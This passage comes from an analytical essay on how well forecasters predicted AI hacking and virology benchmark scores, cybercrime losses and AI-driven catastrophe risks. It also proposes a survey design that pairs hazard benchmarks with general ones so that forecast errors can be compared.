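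The simple methods did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. AI benchmarks are different, and a prediction of no change on MATH would have been badly wrong. The tournament's results do give a reason to use medians and start from the trend when forecasting a hazard benchmark, and a straight line through two early Cybench scores came close to the 2025 result. Harm is more like the tournament's unlikely events, because a forecaster who predicts no catastrophe every year will have an excellent record until one happens.

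The institute also compared participants' accuracy on short-run questions with their estimates of the risk of disasters by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, and many of those had nothing to do with AI, so a link could still appear as more questions resolve, starting with the next batch in 2030.

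The AI Digest survey gives a similar result for beliefs about AI itself. The participants' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2030. Participants who expected such machines later forecast the benchmarks slightly better than the others, if anything, and the difference was small enough to be luck, so the accuracy of the benchmark forecasts, which were about right, gave no reason to prefer 2030 over a later date. The AI Futures Project calls it naive to conclude from that accuracy that 2030 is about right too.

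Someone who forecasts coding benchmarks well probably deserves some extra trust when forecasting a hacking benchmark, because the tasks are so similar. They deserve much less extra trust when forecasting uplift or harm, because those also depend on novices, attackers and defences.

### Harm forecasts without outcomes

In May and June 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel forecast the cybercrime losses that Americans would report to the FBI. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses for 2025, up from $10.3 billion for 2022. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for one forecast assuming slow AI progress through 2030 and another assuming rapid progress. The last column of the table shows what losses would be if they kept growing at the 2022 to 2025 rate of about 27% a year.

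| Year | Median expert, slow AI progress | Median expert, rapid AI progress | Recent growth continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $25 billion | $31 billion | $27 billion |
| 2028 | $35 billion | $50 billion | $43 billion |
| 2031 | $46 billion | $70 billion | $87 billion |

By 2031 the simple trend is above both medians, so even the median forecast for rapid progress implies that growth will slow. Trend extrapolation did well in the tournament, so the experts' forecasts may well be too low. But the trend covers only three years, and the experts did give a one in four chance of losses of at least $93 billion if progress is rapid.

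The FBI's figure for 2026 won't settle much, because both forecasts for that year are conditional on how AI develops through 2030. Until then, nobody will know for certain which of the two to score.

The hacking results can't be used to score these forecasts either. Many panel members expected deception to drive the losses, through deepfakes and personalised messages, and Cybench does not measure either. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI-assisted scams are well documented but that there is limited systematic data on how common or severe they are. Total losses don't show how much AI contributed, so GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* suggests looking for AI-written code in malicious software and following what criminals say about AI tools on their forums. Defenders use AI as well, so losses could fall even if AI's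 hacking ability exceeded every forecast. The full technical report, *Global Cybercrime Damages* (2026), leaves open whether AI's net effect on cybercrime will be good or bad.

The panel also estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Experts and superforecasters gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it occurs, would come by 2031. Multiplying the experts' two medians gives roughly a 16% chance by then. If no such event occurs by 2031, that will favour a sceptic who said 5% over the experts by only about 1.1 to one.

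Another group of experts seems far more worried. MIT Sloan describes a study that divided AI risks into 24 areas and asked about catastrophic outcomes between 2025 and 2030. The experts saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe in 18 of the areas if organisations and governments carry on as they are. If the areas were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85% or more. Comparing that figure with the panel's 16% overstates the gap, because the areas surely aren't independent and the study also counted severe intangible damage. The study's forecast is easier to test than the panel's, because it implies catastrophes in nearly two areas on average by 2030.

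Resolution rules can also leave out real harm. The RAND Forecasting Initiative asked whether an AI-enabled cyberattack would hit critical infrastructure in any of 19 countries before July 2026. The same attack in a country not on the list, such as Spain or Poland, would not have counted.

The median expert in the virology study put the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team of virologists. When o3 matched that team, the forecast of when this would happen was shown to be wrong, but the 1.5% estimate remained untested. Experts also may not believe the higher figure now. Parry and colleagues surveyed a different mix of forecasters after o3's result, and the median risk estimate for 2028 was still 0.3%.

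Experience will show only very slowly which of the two figures is more accurate. A year without an epidemic is 98.5% likely under the higher figure and 99.7% under the lower. If the risk stayed constant, it would take about 57 years without an epidemic for the evidence to favour the lower figure by two to one.

### A survey built for the comparison

Researchers could learn much more from a survey that paired each hazard benchmark with a general one. The two should involve similar work and start from similar scores, with similar room to rise. A set of hacking tasks could go with a set of programming tasks, for example, and questions about failed virology experiments with questions about failed chemistry experiments. Everyone would answer both questions on the same day. The measure of interest is then:

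relative error = progress ratio on the hazard benchmark / progress ratio on the general benchmark

A relative error of 1 means people misjudged both benchmarks equally, and a value above 1 means they underestimated the hazard benchmark more. If AI as a whole moves faster than expected, both progress ratios rise and much of the effect cancels out. In the AI Digest survey for 2025, the relative error for Cybench was about 2.2 against SWE-bench Verified and 1.3 against OSWorld. Because the result depends on the comparison benchmark, researchers need to choose the pairs before they know the outcomes.

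The survey would also need many pairs of hazard and general benchmarks. If people underestimate the hazard benchmark more in three-quarters of pairs, a sign test would need about 23 independent pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting this at the 5% level. Because errors within a year are correlated, the survey would have to run for several years.

One outside tester should run all the models with the same agent, token limit and number of attempts, and with safeguards switched off. At the end, the tester should run the original best model again to catch any change in the test. The tester should promise to publish every score, so that participants don't have to guess which scores companies will withhold.

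Participants should answer separate questions about scores, declarations and uplift. They would forecast the model's score under the fixed conditions, and whether the developer will declare that the model has reached a threshold. The threshold question should use the wording in force on the day of the survey and state how it will be resolved if the developer changes that wording. For uplift, participants would forecast how many novices will succeed with and without AI in a planned trial. They should also estimate the uplift at several possible scores. If they underestimate the score but overestimate the uplift, these estimates would show whether they misjudged the model or its usefulness to a novice.

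The AI Digest survey for 2026 has some of these features. It closed on 25 January, so participants answered at about the same time, though every question was again optional. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026* copies one of the survey's questions, and its rules again cap an AI's costs at a human's wages for the same work. This cap limits testing effort but still lets it vary.

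The larger problem is that other questions copied to Manifold cover time horizons, mathematics, AI research, remote work and public opinion, but not hacking or biological weapons. The AI Futures Project lists uplift among the survey's topics but doesn't link it to either danger.

These questions can show how well participants foresaw general capability in 2026. To find out whether they misjudged hacking capability by as much, researchers would need the same participants to forecast scores on a hacking test. Cybench would no longer work for this, because models have already reached the top of its scale.
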